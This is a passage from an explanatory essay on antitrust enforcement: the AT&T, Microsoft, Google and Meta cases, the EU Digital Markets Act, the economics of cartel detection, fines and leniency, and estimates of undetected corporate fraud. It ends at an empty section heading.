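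The government sued again in November 1974, alleging that AT&T had obstructed makers of rival equipment and new long-distance companies such as MCI. A long-distance company had to connect to AT&T's local networks to reach customers, and AT&T could make that connection slow, expensive or inferior. The trial began in 1981, and AT&T settled in January 1982. On 1 January 1984 it gave up its 22 local companies, which became seven regional firms. It kept long distance, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and became free to sell computers. The regional firms had no reason to favour AT&T and had to connect its competitors on equal terms.

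AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about 55% in 1994. Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer, in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), found that American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19% after the break-up, and that companies outside the old system accounted for the increase. Bell's successors patented less than before but produced about as many top inventions.

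The break-up left the local monopolies in place under new owners, and some of them later merged. One regional company, SBC, bought several others, then bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. Others became part of Verizon. AT&T's old monopoly did not return, because mobile and cable networks gave people other ways to make calls. But the break-up came after AT&T had dominated the telephone business for about seventy years. It was a partial success, though a larger one than the 1956 settlement.

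Standard Oil and the Bell System already consisted of separate companies with their own managers, accounts and territories. A judge could therefore divide them largely by reassigning shares, which is much easier than splitting a single workforce or body of software.

### Microsoft

In the late 1990s, Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers with Intel-compatible processors. Programmers wrote for Windows because it had the most users, and the resulting choice of programs attracted more users. Netscape's web browser threatened Windows' dominance because programs might one day run in a browser on any operating system. Microsoft forbade computer makers to remove its browser, Internet Explorer, and gave companies such as AOL valuable placement in Windows if they promoted Internet Explorer over Netscape.

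The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. In June 2000, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for its operating systems and one for everything else. A year later, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its operating-system monopoly but threw out the break-up. Jackson had held no evidentiary hearing on the remedy and had not adequately explained it, and the appeals court had overturned some of the violations on which the order was based. The court also removed Jackson from the case for talking to reporters about it.

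The government then abandoned the break-up, and in November 2002 a new judge approved a settlement. It barred Microsoft from retaliating against computer makers that supported its rivals, and required it to disclose technical information so that other companies' software could work with Windows. A committee of three experts monitored its compliance. The decree expired in 2011. Microsoft also paid AOL $750 million in 2003 and Sun Microsystems nearly $2 billion in 2004 to resolve private claims.

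Windows still ran on about nine in ten personal computers a decade later. Netscape never recovered, but Internet Explorer lost most of its users to Firefox and Google's Chrome, and computing moved to phones, where Microsoft failed. Some of Microsoft's former opponents credit the decree, arguing that without oversight the company would have used Internet Explorer to keep Google from reaching its customers. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the case had distracted Microsoft from its phone software, but he had an interest in blaming the lawsuit for a commercial failure, and we can't know what would have happened without it. Microsoft kept the monopoly at the centre of the case and lost the browser market late, so this outcome is partial too.

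### Google's two cases

In October 2020, the Justice Department and 11 states sued Google over its search engine, which handled about 90% of American searches. Google had paid phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers to make its search engine the default on their products. These payments exceeded $26 billion in 2021. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the contracts were illegal because they deprived rivals of users. Search engines use data on what people type and click to improve their results, so a rival with few users has trouble improving its results enough to attract more.

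The US District Court for the District of Columbia set the remedies in September 2025 in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts for its search engine, browser, assistant or Gemini AI app. It can still pay for default positions, but only for a year at a time. It must share some search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results while they develop their own technology. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, or to require it to sell its Android operating system if competition failed to recover.

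The final judgment followed in December and runs for six years. A technical committee helps the government enforce it. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) requires competitors to prove every year that they still intend to compete if they want to keep receiving the data. By October 2026, Google and the government were back in court over how to carry out the order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that enforcers wanted more than the judge had intended. Such disputes are a recurring drawback of behavioural remedies.

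Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it won by "competition on the merits", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government wants the appeals court to uphold the finding of a violation and stop the payments. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to hear argument as soon as 9 December 2026.

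The advertising case concerns the software that fills ad space on web pages. When someone opens a news site, the publisher's ad server offers the space to an exchange, where advertisers bid for it in a fraction of a second. Google owned a leading ad server, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX. Publishers who wanted full access to the bids on AdX had to use DFP. The government sued in January 2023, and in April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in Virginia that Google had illegally monopolised both markets and tied the two products.

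On 2 September 2026 Brinkema refused to make Google sell AdX or DFP, and her reasons became public two weeks later. Google must instead connect both products to Prebid, a free system that publishers use to collect bids, and send live AdX bids to competing ad servers. It must also disclose more about its auctions and stop favouring itself in bidding. The Department of Justice (2026) called the order substantial and noted that Brinkema had accepted ending Google's monopolies as a proper aim, though she did not order the break-up that the department had said this aim required.

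### Meta, and the trials to come

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It wanted Meta to sell both, arguing that Meta had bought the companies most likely to threaten Facebook. On 18 November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta because the FTC had failed to prove a separate market for "personal social networking", in which people mainly keep up with friends and family (Rosner and Jacobson, 2025, *FTC Loses Challenge to Meta's Instagram and WhatsApp Deals*). He found that Meta also competes with TikTok and YouTube, and that it had no monopoly in that wider market.

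The five years between complaint and judgment mattered a great deal because TikTok grew enormously in that time. The FTC appealed in January 2026. It argues that Judge Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued, not when the case reached trial (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). If Boasberg is right about the law, a firm can win such a case because its monopoly ended before trial, even if the monopoly was illegal for years. That rule can reasonably be defended, since breaking up a firm that no longer has monopoly power would do little for competition, but it does nothing to deter other firms from buying their rivals.

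The monopolisation cases against Amazon and Apple have not yet gone to trial. The FTC accuses Amazon of punishing merchants who sell more cheaply elsewhere and of pressing merchants to use its delivery services. The Justice Department accuses Apple of limiting other companies' apps and devices so that iPhone owners find it hard to leave. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts the two agencies' record in trying to break up major technology companies at no wins and three losses.

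| Case | Suit to remedy | Years | Kind of remedy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1906–1911 | 4½ | Structural | Partial |
| AT&T, first suit | 1949–1956 | 7 | Behavioural | Partial |
| AT&T, second suit | 1974–1984 | 9 | Structural | Partial |
| Microsoft | 1998–2002 | 4½ | Behavioural, after the reversal of a break-up | Partial |
| Google, search | 2020–2025 | 5 | Behavioural, under appeal | Failed so far |
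| Google, advertising | 2023–2026 | 3½ | Behavioural | Failed so far |
| Meta | 2020–2025 (judgment) | 5 | None, under appeal | Failed so far |

The table counts years from the government's complaint, so it leaves out the time before anyone sued. Google's search contracts had been harming competition for more than a decade by the time Mehta ruled. The "failed so far" entries for Google could change as the orders take effect. Meta's entry is the most arguable, because if TikTok really does constrain Meta, competition has limited its power even though the court declined to. The table also covers only famous cases, not every case.

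### Should the judges have broken Google up?

Sandeep Vaheesan of the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both Google cases, thinks the judges identified Google's illegal methods but let it keep them. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) mainly criticizes the payments for default positions and the common ownership of AdX and DFP. State enforcers also object to the payments, warning that Google can buy new defaults with the profits from its old ones (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Investors did not seem to expect much damage. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, had risen 45% in the year since the search ruling, adding $1.3 trillion to its value (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). Much of that rise reflects enthusiasm for AI, so on its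 own it is weak evidence about the remedy.

A ban on Google favouring itself also works only if someone can tell when it happens, which is hard when its exchange handles some 55 million requests a second. The Justice Department warned Brinkema that if Google kept all its advertising tools, it could adjust its algorithms in ways too difficult to detect.

Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome partly because he lacked clear enough evidence that the company's illegal conduct had caused its monopoly. A break-up requires clearer evidence of this than a finding of liability does, and Google had also won users with a better search engine and years of investment. He also thought a sale would reach well beyond the violation, since over 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States and Google had built Chrome itself rather than buying a rival. Chrome depends on Google's security systems, data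 storage and engineers, and might have become worse without them. The government's own expert estimated that a sale would shift only 7% of the market to rivals.

Mehta agreed that banning Google's payments for default placement could open the market. The same expert predicted that a ban might move 31% of searches to competitors, though Mehta found that estimate too speculative. He refused the ban mainly because phone makers, carriers and browser developers depend on the money. Under a ban, some would have to choose between giving Google the default for nothing and offering customers an inferior search engine.

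Brinkema's objections were more practical. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her as calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed". Digiday reports that during the trial she doubted whether a suitable buyer existed, since a purchase by a company like Microsoft would need its own antitrust review. A sale would probably also have had to wait for years of appeals in a quickly changing market.

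Both judges also pointed to AI. When the search case went to trial in 2023, no witness described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. By the remedies hearing in 2025, tens of millions of people were using them for questions they would once have typed into Google. Brinkema thought AI had changed advertising technology less, but that it might change the market before a long breakup of Google's business was finished. The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* defends the search decision on similar grounds and argues that any firm is now unlikely to build a conventional search engine to rival Google's.

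The practical objections seem strong in the case of Chrome, because separating it might have been costly and would have changed little. The causation argument is less convincing. Mehta accepted that even Google's quality was partly due to the illegal contracts, which supplied the users and data that improved it. A demanding causation test favours the firms that have excluded rivals for longest, because their products have improved most relative to their rivals' and it is therefore hardest to show that exclusion caused their dominance.

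The prediction that AI will end Google's dominance may well prove right, as small computers ended IBM's. But when Mehta wrote, no rival had taken market share from Google and no new competitor had entered search. Google is also among the leading AI developers, so it could carry its dominance from search into AI. Mehta took that risk seriously enough to extend the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini. Delay weakened the government's position in all three recent cases, because a market that changes during a long lawsuit gives the judge a reason to do less.

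### Europe's duties in advance

The European Union has tried to avoid this delay. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules that large digital platforms must follow from the start, so the European Commission does not have to prove that each breach harmed competition. A company qualifies as a "gatekeeper" mainly by size. It is usually presumed to be one if it has €7.5 billion in yearly European turnover or a market value of €75 billion, plus a service such as a search engine or app store with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. It can try to rebut that presumption. Among other rules, gatekeepers may not rank their own services above competitors' in search results and must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

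The first six gatekeepers were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance (which owns TikTok), Meta and Microsoft, and their duties took effect in March 2024. Booking joined them later. In April 2025 the Commission imposed the first fines, of €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta (Noerr, *EU digital competition law*, 2026). On 23 July 2026 it announced two more, both on Google, of €460 million for favouring its own services in search and €430 million for restricting how developers could direct customers to offers outside its Play store (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

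The maximum fine is 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) puts the search fine at 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover, for a breach that lasted 28 months. That is about half a day's revenue. If Google gained more than that by favouring its own services, the fine alone would not have deterred it, even if it had known it would be fined. For systematic breaches the Commission can also order a company to sell a business, but it has not done so.

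The Commission's larger aim is to change conduct. Google had 60 days to comply, and Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026) reports that regulators already saw "substantial progress" in its proposals for search. The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) described further fines as unlikely and noted that the Commission had acted despite American threats of retaliatory tariffs. The DMA has also changed conduct without a fine. According to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Markets Act (DMA)*, hotels and other businesses on Booking.com can now set their own prices on other sites. In 2026 the Commission also ordered Google to give competing AI services equal access to Android features and to share search data with other search engines. Its preliminary view is that the rules should also cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

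Europe's search decision came 28 months after the duty took effect, while the American search case took almost five years from complaint to remedies. The DMA was faster, but this comparison overstates the difference because it leaves out the years lawmakers spent writing the act, and the companies can still appeal. Duties set in advance also work best against conduct that lawmakers have already seen. Many of the DMA's rules came from earlier European cases against the same companies, and the rules may not cover a new way of excluding rivals.

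### What enforcement achieves

Economists disagree about how much good monopoly cases do. Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston reviewed landmark monopolisation, price-fixing and merger cases in *Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare?* (2003) and found little evidence that consumers had benefited. In several of the monopoly cases, the remedy came late or changed little, and prices did not clearly fall. They treated AT&T as a partial exception because long-distance calls became cheaper, but argued that the telephone regulator could have brought about the same competition without a break-up.

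Jonathan Baker replied in *The Case for Antitrust Enforcement* (2003) that counting the results of individual lawsuits misses most of the law's benefit, which comes from deterring harmful conduct. Baker looked at periods when firms had little to fear from the law. In the 1930s, for example, the federal government let industries agree on codes that limited competition, and firms used that freedom to raise prices. Such episodes are good evidence that antitrust law as a whole restrains firms, but weaker evidence that it restrains monopolisation, because most of the conduct in them was collusion between competitors.

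*Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity* (2023), by Tania Babina and co-authors, reaches a similar conclusion to Baker from a much broader set of cases, all 3,055 antitrust lawsuits that the Justice Department brought between 1971 and 2018. It compares industries that mainly serve local customers in the states where the department sued with the same industries elsewhere. After a lawsuit, employment rose by 5.4% and the number of businesses by 4.1%, and the increases lasted. Wages rose too, while sales rose by less than employment, which suggests that firms produced more and charged less. Some of the difference may reflect where the department chose to sue, because it does not choose its targets at random. The lawsuits also include many price-fixing cases against local firms, which are usually easier to prove than monopolisation and carry fines and prison sentences.

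## Cartel law: detection rates, fines and leniency

Price-fixing is easier to prove than monopolisation because the agreement is itself the offence. Cartel members may also share out customers or territories, or decide in advance who will win a contract. American prosecutors need evidence that the firms agreed, such as notes of a meeting or testimony from someone who attended, but they don't have to define a market or show that the firms had monopoly power. Convicted companies pay fines, managers can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for triple damages. The European Commission also fines companies, but it can't imprison anyone.

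Cartels are also the offence for which Becker's deterrence condition is easiest to check against data. A cartel's gain is roughly the extra amount customers paid, which economists can estimate by comparing prices with and without the cartel. Authorities have convicted hundreds of cartels and recorded when each began and ended.

### Why members cheat, and how cartels police themselves

Suppose four firms make the same chemical and together earn $40 million a year by keeping its price high, or $10 million each. Any one of them could cut its price slightly, take nearly all the customers and earn close to $40 million a year until the others responded. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, give the standard condition for resisting this temptation. Let n be the number of members and δ the value today of a dollar of profit one period from now, where a period is the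 time the others take to respond. If cheating ends the cartel and leaves no profit afterwards, a member does better by staying loyal when

(1/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) ≥ 1, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Four firms need a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.75 to sustain collusion, and ten firms need at least 0.9. Collusion is therefore easier when there are few members, when they can wait for their profits, and when they notice cheating quickly. A firm close to bankruptcy is a poor partner because it may not survive to collect the later profits.

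The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts would usually destroy cartels. Later theorists replied that the threat of a price war could deter members from cheating. In the studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, successful cartels used such threats but put more effort into monitoring their members. Members report their sales to each other, to a trade association or to an outside auditor. Senior executives often set policy, while junior managers meet more frequently to check the figures. Many international cartels give each member its own territory, so a sale in another member's territory is enough to expose cheating.

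In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), Levenstein and Suslow examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. A third had a scheme for compensating members whose sales fell short of their agreed share, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, but retaliation may not have been the cause, since a cartel that has to punish its members is probably in trouble already.

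The sales reports and meetings that members use to monitor each other and hold a cartel together are also the evidence a prosecutor needs to prove that it existed.

### How long cartels last

In their 2006 review of cartel studies, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many collapsed within a year, many others lasted five to ten years, and a few survived for decades. The 81 international cartels lasted longer, with a mean of 8.1 years and a median of 7.

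Authorities ended almost 80% of those 81 cartels, but every cartel in the sample had been convicted, so the figure is weak evidence about cartels that never were. A cartel that collapsed unnoticed after six months would probably never have entered the data.

Markets also end cartels, mainly when outsiders enter or when members can't agree on how to adapt to new conditions. Roche and other producers were fixing the price of vitamin B6 when Chinese manufacturers outside the cartel raised their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. By 1994 the members had decided to give up. Six of the 81 cartels ended mainly because of cheating, but in many others members cheated for years without destroying the agreement.

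If a cartel controls prices for seven years before it dissolves, the constraint counts as a partial success, because the members lost their power late. Conviction does not always stop collusion either. Some firms bidding for Japanese government contracts continued to collude after they were convicted.

### The chance of getting caught

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that a cartel's chance of being caught in a given year was at most 13% to 17%. Undetected cartels can't be counted directly, so they used the lifespans of detected ones, drawn from 184 cases that the U.S. Justice Department won between 1961 and 1988. Their model assumes that cartels form at random and end at a constant yearly rate, so the average lifespan is one divided by that rate. An average of between six and seven years, for example, implies a rate of about 15% a year.

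*Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) applied the same method to the European Commission's convictions since 1969 and estimated a 12.9% to 13.3% chance of detection a year. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) estimated 10.7% for Spanish cartels.

These figures are upper limits because the method measures how quickly cartels end, whatever the reason. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, separate the two possibilities. Let k be the yearly chance that a cartel collapses by itself and q the yearly chance that the authorities catch an active cartel. The chance that it ends in a given year is then

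1 − (1 − k)(1 − q).

Suppose a cartel has a 15% chance of ending each year, either because the authorities catch it or because it collapses by itself. If cartels never collapse by themselves, the yearly chance of being caught is 15%. But if the yearly chance of collapse is 10%, the chance of being caught is only 5.6%, since 0.90 × 0.944 = 0.85. Both cases produce the same lifespans, so lifespans can't show which is right. In the second case, the authorities would eventually catch only 37% of cartels, assuming that a cartel is no easier to catch in the year it collapses. Other collapse rates would put that share anywhere from almost none to almost all.

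Researchers have often overlooked this. Harrington and Wei list several, including one of themselves, who took 15% as the yearly chance of conviction. They also cite a court brief in which economists and professors used the yearly estimates to suggest that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected. The estimates do not support that conclusion, which concerns the whole lifetime of a conspiracy.

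The cartels that authorities catch may also differ from those they miss. The sample can overrepresent cartels that were easy to detect, which tends to make its lifespans too short, and cartels stable enough to survive until someone found them, which tends to make them too long. In most of Harrington and Wei's simulations, the average lifespan of discovered cartels was within 20% of the true average. They estimate that a cartel has a 17% chance each year of ending, through collapse, discovery or both.

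García-Verdugo and colleagues describe a different approach by Peter Ormosi. Biologists estimate animals' chance of capture by tagging those they catch, releasing them and counting how many turn up in the next catch. Ormosi treated convicted companies as the tagged animals and looked at how often the European Commission caught them again. He estimated that the yearly chance of being caught mostly stayed between 10% and 20% from 1985 to 2009. This is also an upper limit, but its agreement with the earlier figures is some reassurance that they are not badly wrong as limits.

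### Working out the penalty

The calculation also depends on the overcharge, the percentage by which a cartel raises prices. John Connor has collected overcharge estimates going back to 1700. *Does Crime Pay?* (Connor and Lande 2019) reports a median of 23% across 1,705 of these estimates. The mean is much higher, at 49% in an earlier version of the data, because a few cartels had very large overcharges.

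Boyer and Kotchoni (2015), in *How Much Do Cartels Overcharge*, point out that these numbers are estimates from varied sources and methods. After correcting for bias, they get a mean overcharge of 15.5% and a median of 16%. An overcharge of 20% therefore lies between the two medians.

Take a market where yearly sales would be 100 at competitive prices. A cartel raises the price by 20% for six years. To keep the sum simple, suppose that customers buy as much as before, that running the cartel costs nothing and that detection always leads to conviction. The cartel gains 20 a year, or 120 in all. If the authorities have a 15% chance of catching it each year, their chance over six years is

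1 − 0.85⁶ = 62%.

To deter the cartel, the total penalty, including any money it has to hand back, must exceed 120 ÷ 0.62, or about 193. If the authorities only ever catch a quarter of cartels, it must exceed 120 ÷ 0.25, or 480.

Both figures are somewhat too high, because they include six years of profit even if the authorities catch the cartel in the first. García-Verdugo and colleagues describe a test by Marie-Laure Allain and co-authors that avoids this by considering one year at a time. Members who continue for another year gain 20 and run a 15% risk of the penalty, so a penalty above 20 ÷ 0.15 = 133 should be enough to make them stop. If the risk is instead one in four over six years, which is equivalent to 4.7% a year, the threshold rises to 427.

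The choice of test matters much less than the detection rate, which is also the least certain number in the sum.

### What cartels actually pay

In *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy: Crime Pays* (2012), Connor and Lande compared penalties with gains for 75 cartels that had faced American sanctions. They added up company and individual fines, settlements with customers, and prison time, which they valued at $6 million a year. To estimate the penalty needed to deter each cartel, they divided its overcharges by an assumed 25% to 30% lifetime chance of detection, a range they considered generous. On average, the actual penalties were between 9% and 21% of the level needed. Only two of the 75 cartels clearly faced penalties near or above that level.

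At those rates, the cartel that needed a penalty of 480 would have paid between 43 and 101. That is less than the 120 it gained, so it would have profited even if it had been certain to be caught.

Triple damages usually come to much less than three times the overcharge. Connor and Lande found that in 71 American cases the median settlement returned 37% of the overcharge to customers, since most plaintiffs settle and courts rarely add interest for the years they waited. Fines also start from a low base, because the federal sentencing guidelines presume an overcharge of 10%, less than half the median Connor found. Nobody was imprisoned in 48 of the 75 cases, so valuing prison at ten times as much would barely change the overall result.

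The calculation leaves out some costs to the companies, including legal fees, management time and damage to their reputation. Connor and Lande think these are small, and cite evidence that share prices fell by less than 1% on average when price-fixing fines became public. The calculation also omits some of the harm, such as the losses of customers who stopped buying at the higher price. The sample covers about half of the international cartels convicted in the United States between 1990 and 2005, and the results may differ for smaller local cartels. Few managers would know their odds of being caught, and deterring an overconfident one would take a heavier penalty than the calculation implies.

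More serious objections concern the overcharge estimates and the detection rate. If every overcharge estimate were 30% lower, which would bring Connor's median down to Boyer and Kotchoni's, and the authorities caught 62% of cartels, penalties would be between about a third and three-fifths of the level needed for deterrence. Lowering the estimates further could close the gap, and Boyer and Kotchoni did reduce the mean by far more than the median. But much of that reduction presumably comes from the few cartels with extreme estimates. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that penalties are too low for a typical cartel, but not that they are five times too low.

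Economists also disagree about whether European fines are too low. Allain and co-authors, using their less demanding test, found evidence that the fines are not too low. Monnier and Combe (2011), in *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe*, compared fines with illicit gains in 64 Commission decisions between 1975 and 2009 and judged the fines moderate whatever the probability of detection.

Few firms could pay a penalty of 480, which is almost five years' sales in the example, so the authorities have to catch more cartels instead of raising fines that high.

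### Turning members against each other

Leniency programmes reward cartel members for confessing. The US Justice Department had offered leniency since 1978, but on uncertain terms, and received about one application a year. In 1993 it made immunity automatic for the first member to come forward before an investigation began, and possible in some cases after one had begun. Applications rose to about two a month. The European Commission introduced its own programme in 1996 and strengthened it in 2002.

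A cartel member that decides to confess has its lawyers ask the competition authority whether another member has already applied for leniency. If it is first, it reserves its place, hands over documents and makes its managers available as witnesses. The authority can then search the other members' offices, often on the same morning in several countries. The first company escapes the fine and, in the United States, its cooperating managers escape prosecution. Companies that confess later get a reduced fine at best, and customers can still sue all the members, including the first to confess.

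The rule works by making each member less sure of the others. Suppose two firms are in a cartel, each would pay $100 million if convicted, and each expects another $50 million in profit if the cartel survives. The authority has a 20% chance of convicting them without help. Staying silent is then worth, in millions,

0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20,

so neither firm has any reason to confess. Now offer immunity to the first to come forward, and suppose each firm sees a 30% chance that the other will take it. The chance of exposure rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44%, and silence is worth

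0.56 × 50 − 0.44 × 100 = −16.

The first firm to confess pays no fine, so in this example a firm should confess once it puts the chance that its partner will betray it above one in six. Each firm also knows that its partner is making the same calculation, which makes betrayal even more likely.

Giancarlo Spagnolo has shown that leniency may strengthen a cartel if the discount on fines is too small. A loyal member can then afford to report one that cheats, and the threat of a report deters members from cheating.

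### Does leniency work?

Companies do seem to decide whether to confess much as the calculation implies. The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over the vitamins cartel, told the authorities about another cartel in methionine, an animal-feed ingredient. That cartel had stopped having much effect on prices because Monsanto, a large and growing producer, had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention a third cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market. The European Commission later found that the company had taken part in that one too. Similarly, Shell reported a wax cartel in March 2005, a month after the cartel's members had failed to agree on prices at a meeting in Hamburg.

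If companies mostly report cartels that are no longer profitable, leniency removes less harm than the number of confessions implies. In Levenstein and Suslow's sample, cartels that ended through a leniency application had lasted 10.3 years on average, longer than the rest. Some confessions also come only after the authorities have begun to investigate. These help convict the other members, but they did not prompt the investigation. Zhou (2016) found, however, that the EU's 2002 reform increased the rate of confessions made before an investigation began.

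It is harder to tell whether leniency stops cartels from forming. A rise in convictions could mean that the authorities are catching a larger share of cartels, or that there are more cartels to catch. The model in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) predicts that if leniency improves both detection and deterrence, discoveries should jump when the programme begins, as existing cartels are exposed, and then fall as fewer cartels form. Miller tested this on every price-fixing indictment and similar federal charge over twenty years around the 1993 reform, and found the predicted rise and fall.

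That pattern is decent evidence of deterrence but could have other causes. In the mid-1990s an executive at Archer Daniels Midland helped the FBI record meetings of a cartel in lysine, another feed ingredient, and the case drew prosecutors' attention to international cartels. The remaining members may also have become better at hiding. Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, looked at more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found no significant effect from the stronger leniency policy. They did find that cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high, as the condition on δ predicts. Zhou notes that results for the EU are also mixed.

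In most places, the number of detected cartels rises after a leniency programme starts and then gradually declines. The decline may mean that fewer cartels exist, as competition officials hope, or that confession has become less attractive. A company that admits price-fixing gives its customers a reason to sue, and a member of a global cartel may have to confess to a dozen authorities at once. Lapenta (2023), in *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes*, a background note for the OECD, advises authorities not to rely too heavily on leniency and to combine it with severe penalties and their own methods of detection. The example of the two firms supports this advice. If the authority could never convict without a confession, each firm would confess only if it put the chance of the other betraying it above one in three, and two firms that trusted each other would have nothing to fear.

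Leniency works only when at least two firms are involved, each able to leave without the others' consent and each holding evidence that would convict the rest. The reward must also be worth more to a member than its share of future profits, and members must believe that the authority will keep its promise. Companies whose pricing software has learned not to undercut rivals may have no agreement to confess. A monopolist that excludes competitors by itself has no partner who could report it, although one of its employees may.

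## Fraud law: how frauds are found and what happens to the firms

Fraud usually involves a single firm, so an employee is often best placed to report it. A company commits fraud when it deliberately deceives people about something that matters to their decisions, usually to get their money. The deception gives it power it could not have earned. Investors overpay for its shares, banks lend to it, able people join it, and it can use its overpriced shares to buy honest competitors. It also gains time, because regulators and creditors seldom interfere with a company that looks healthy.

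This power lasts only as long as people believe the company. A fraudulent company can lose its funding within days of being exposed, whereas a monopolist whose methods become public still has customers with nowhere else to go. For a fraud to be stopped, someone has to notice it and report it, other people have to believe the report, and a court, a regulator or the market has to act on it. If each of these four steps has a 75% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening is 0.75⁴, or 32%. Bernard Madoff paid old investors with new investors' money for many years, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, failed to stop him despite receiving six substantive complaints.

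### How much fraud stays hidden

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and the auditor of Enron, an energy-trading company whose accounts were found in late 2001 to be false. It also audited about a fifth of America's large public companies, which all had to find new auditors after it collapsed. The new auditors had strong reasons to look hard at accounts that Andersen had approved, as did journalists, the companies' own directors and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls).

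Dyck and colleagues looked at companies with assets above $750 million, and at frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. In each group, the share of companies with an exposed fraud is the share committing fraud, F, multiplied by the chance of detection, d:

exposed share = F × d.

Suppose that F was the same in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, so that their d was 1. Dividing one group's exposed share by the other's removes F and leaves the chance of detection in normal conditions:

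normal d = exposed share at other companies ÷ exposed share at former Andersen clients.

The published results correspond to 14 auditor-exposed frauds among the other companies (0.58%) and 7 among the former Andersen clients (1.98%), so the normal chance of detection is 0.58 ÷ 1.98, or 0.29. The same calculation gives 0.34 for accounts that companies later had to correct (excluding clerical errors), 0.47 for securities fraud in general, and 0.52 for accounting cases that the SEC pursued. New auditors are better at finding false accounts than other kinds of deception, so Dyck and colleagues prefer an estimate that pools auditor-exposed frauds with corrected accounts, which is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45).

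The estimate would be too low if Andersen's clients had already been more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from 1998 to 2000, and none showed a significant sign of this. It would also be too low if the scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that were coming anyway. In that case, the other companies should later have had a higher rate of exposed fraud than Andersen's former clients, but the two groups had similar rates from 2004 to 2006.

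The assumption that every fraud at a former Andersen client came to light is surely false, as Dyck and colleagues accept. But if some stayed hidden, the normal chance of detection is even lower than a third and fraud is even more common. A more troubling problem is that nervous new auditors may have demanded corrections that others would have let pass, or lawyers may have found it easier to win settlements from companies that Andersen had audited. Some of the extra cases would then reflect greater suspicion of those companies rather than better detection of fraud, and the true chance of detection would be higher. Auditors exposed only 21 frauds in the two groups together, so "about a third" is as precise as the evidence allows.

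In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large public companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that come to light, gives an estimate that about 10% were committing fraud in any given year, with an interval from 7% to 14%. The detected cases are alleged frauds that led to a shareholder lawsuit and a settlement of at least $3 million. Companies almost always settle before a verdict, so nobody has proved that they meant to deceive. Some cases concern withholding information rather than falsifying accounts. Shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's, for example, for not telling them that its revenue depended on fixing prices with Christie's.

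Other methods mostly give similar or higher figures. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey of finance chiefs that put the share of companies misrepresenting their earnings at 18%, and a statistical model that estimated that 73% of chief executives manipulated their accounts and that their chance of detection was 6%. The figures depend heavily on what counts as fraud. By Dyck and colleagues' own method, 41% of large companies had errors in their accounts that were more than clerical, though many of those errors may have mattered little.

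### Who exposes it

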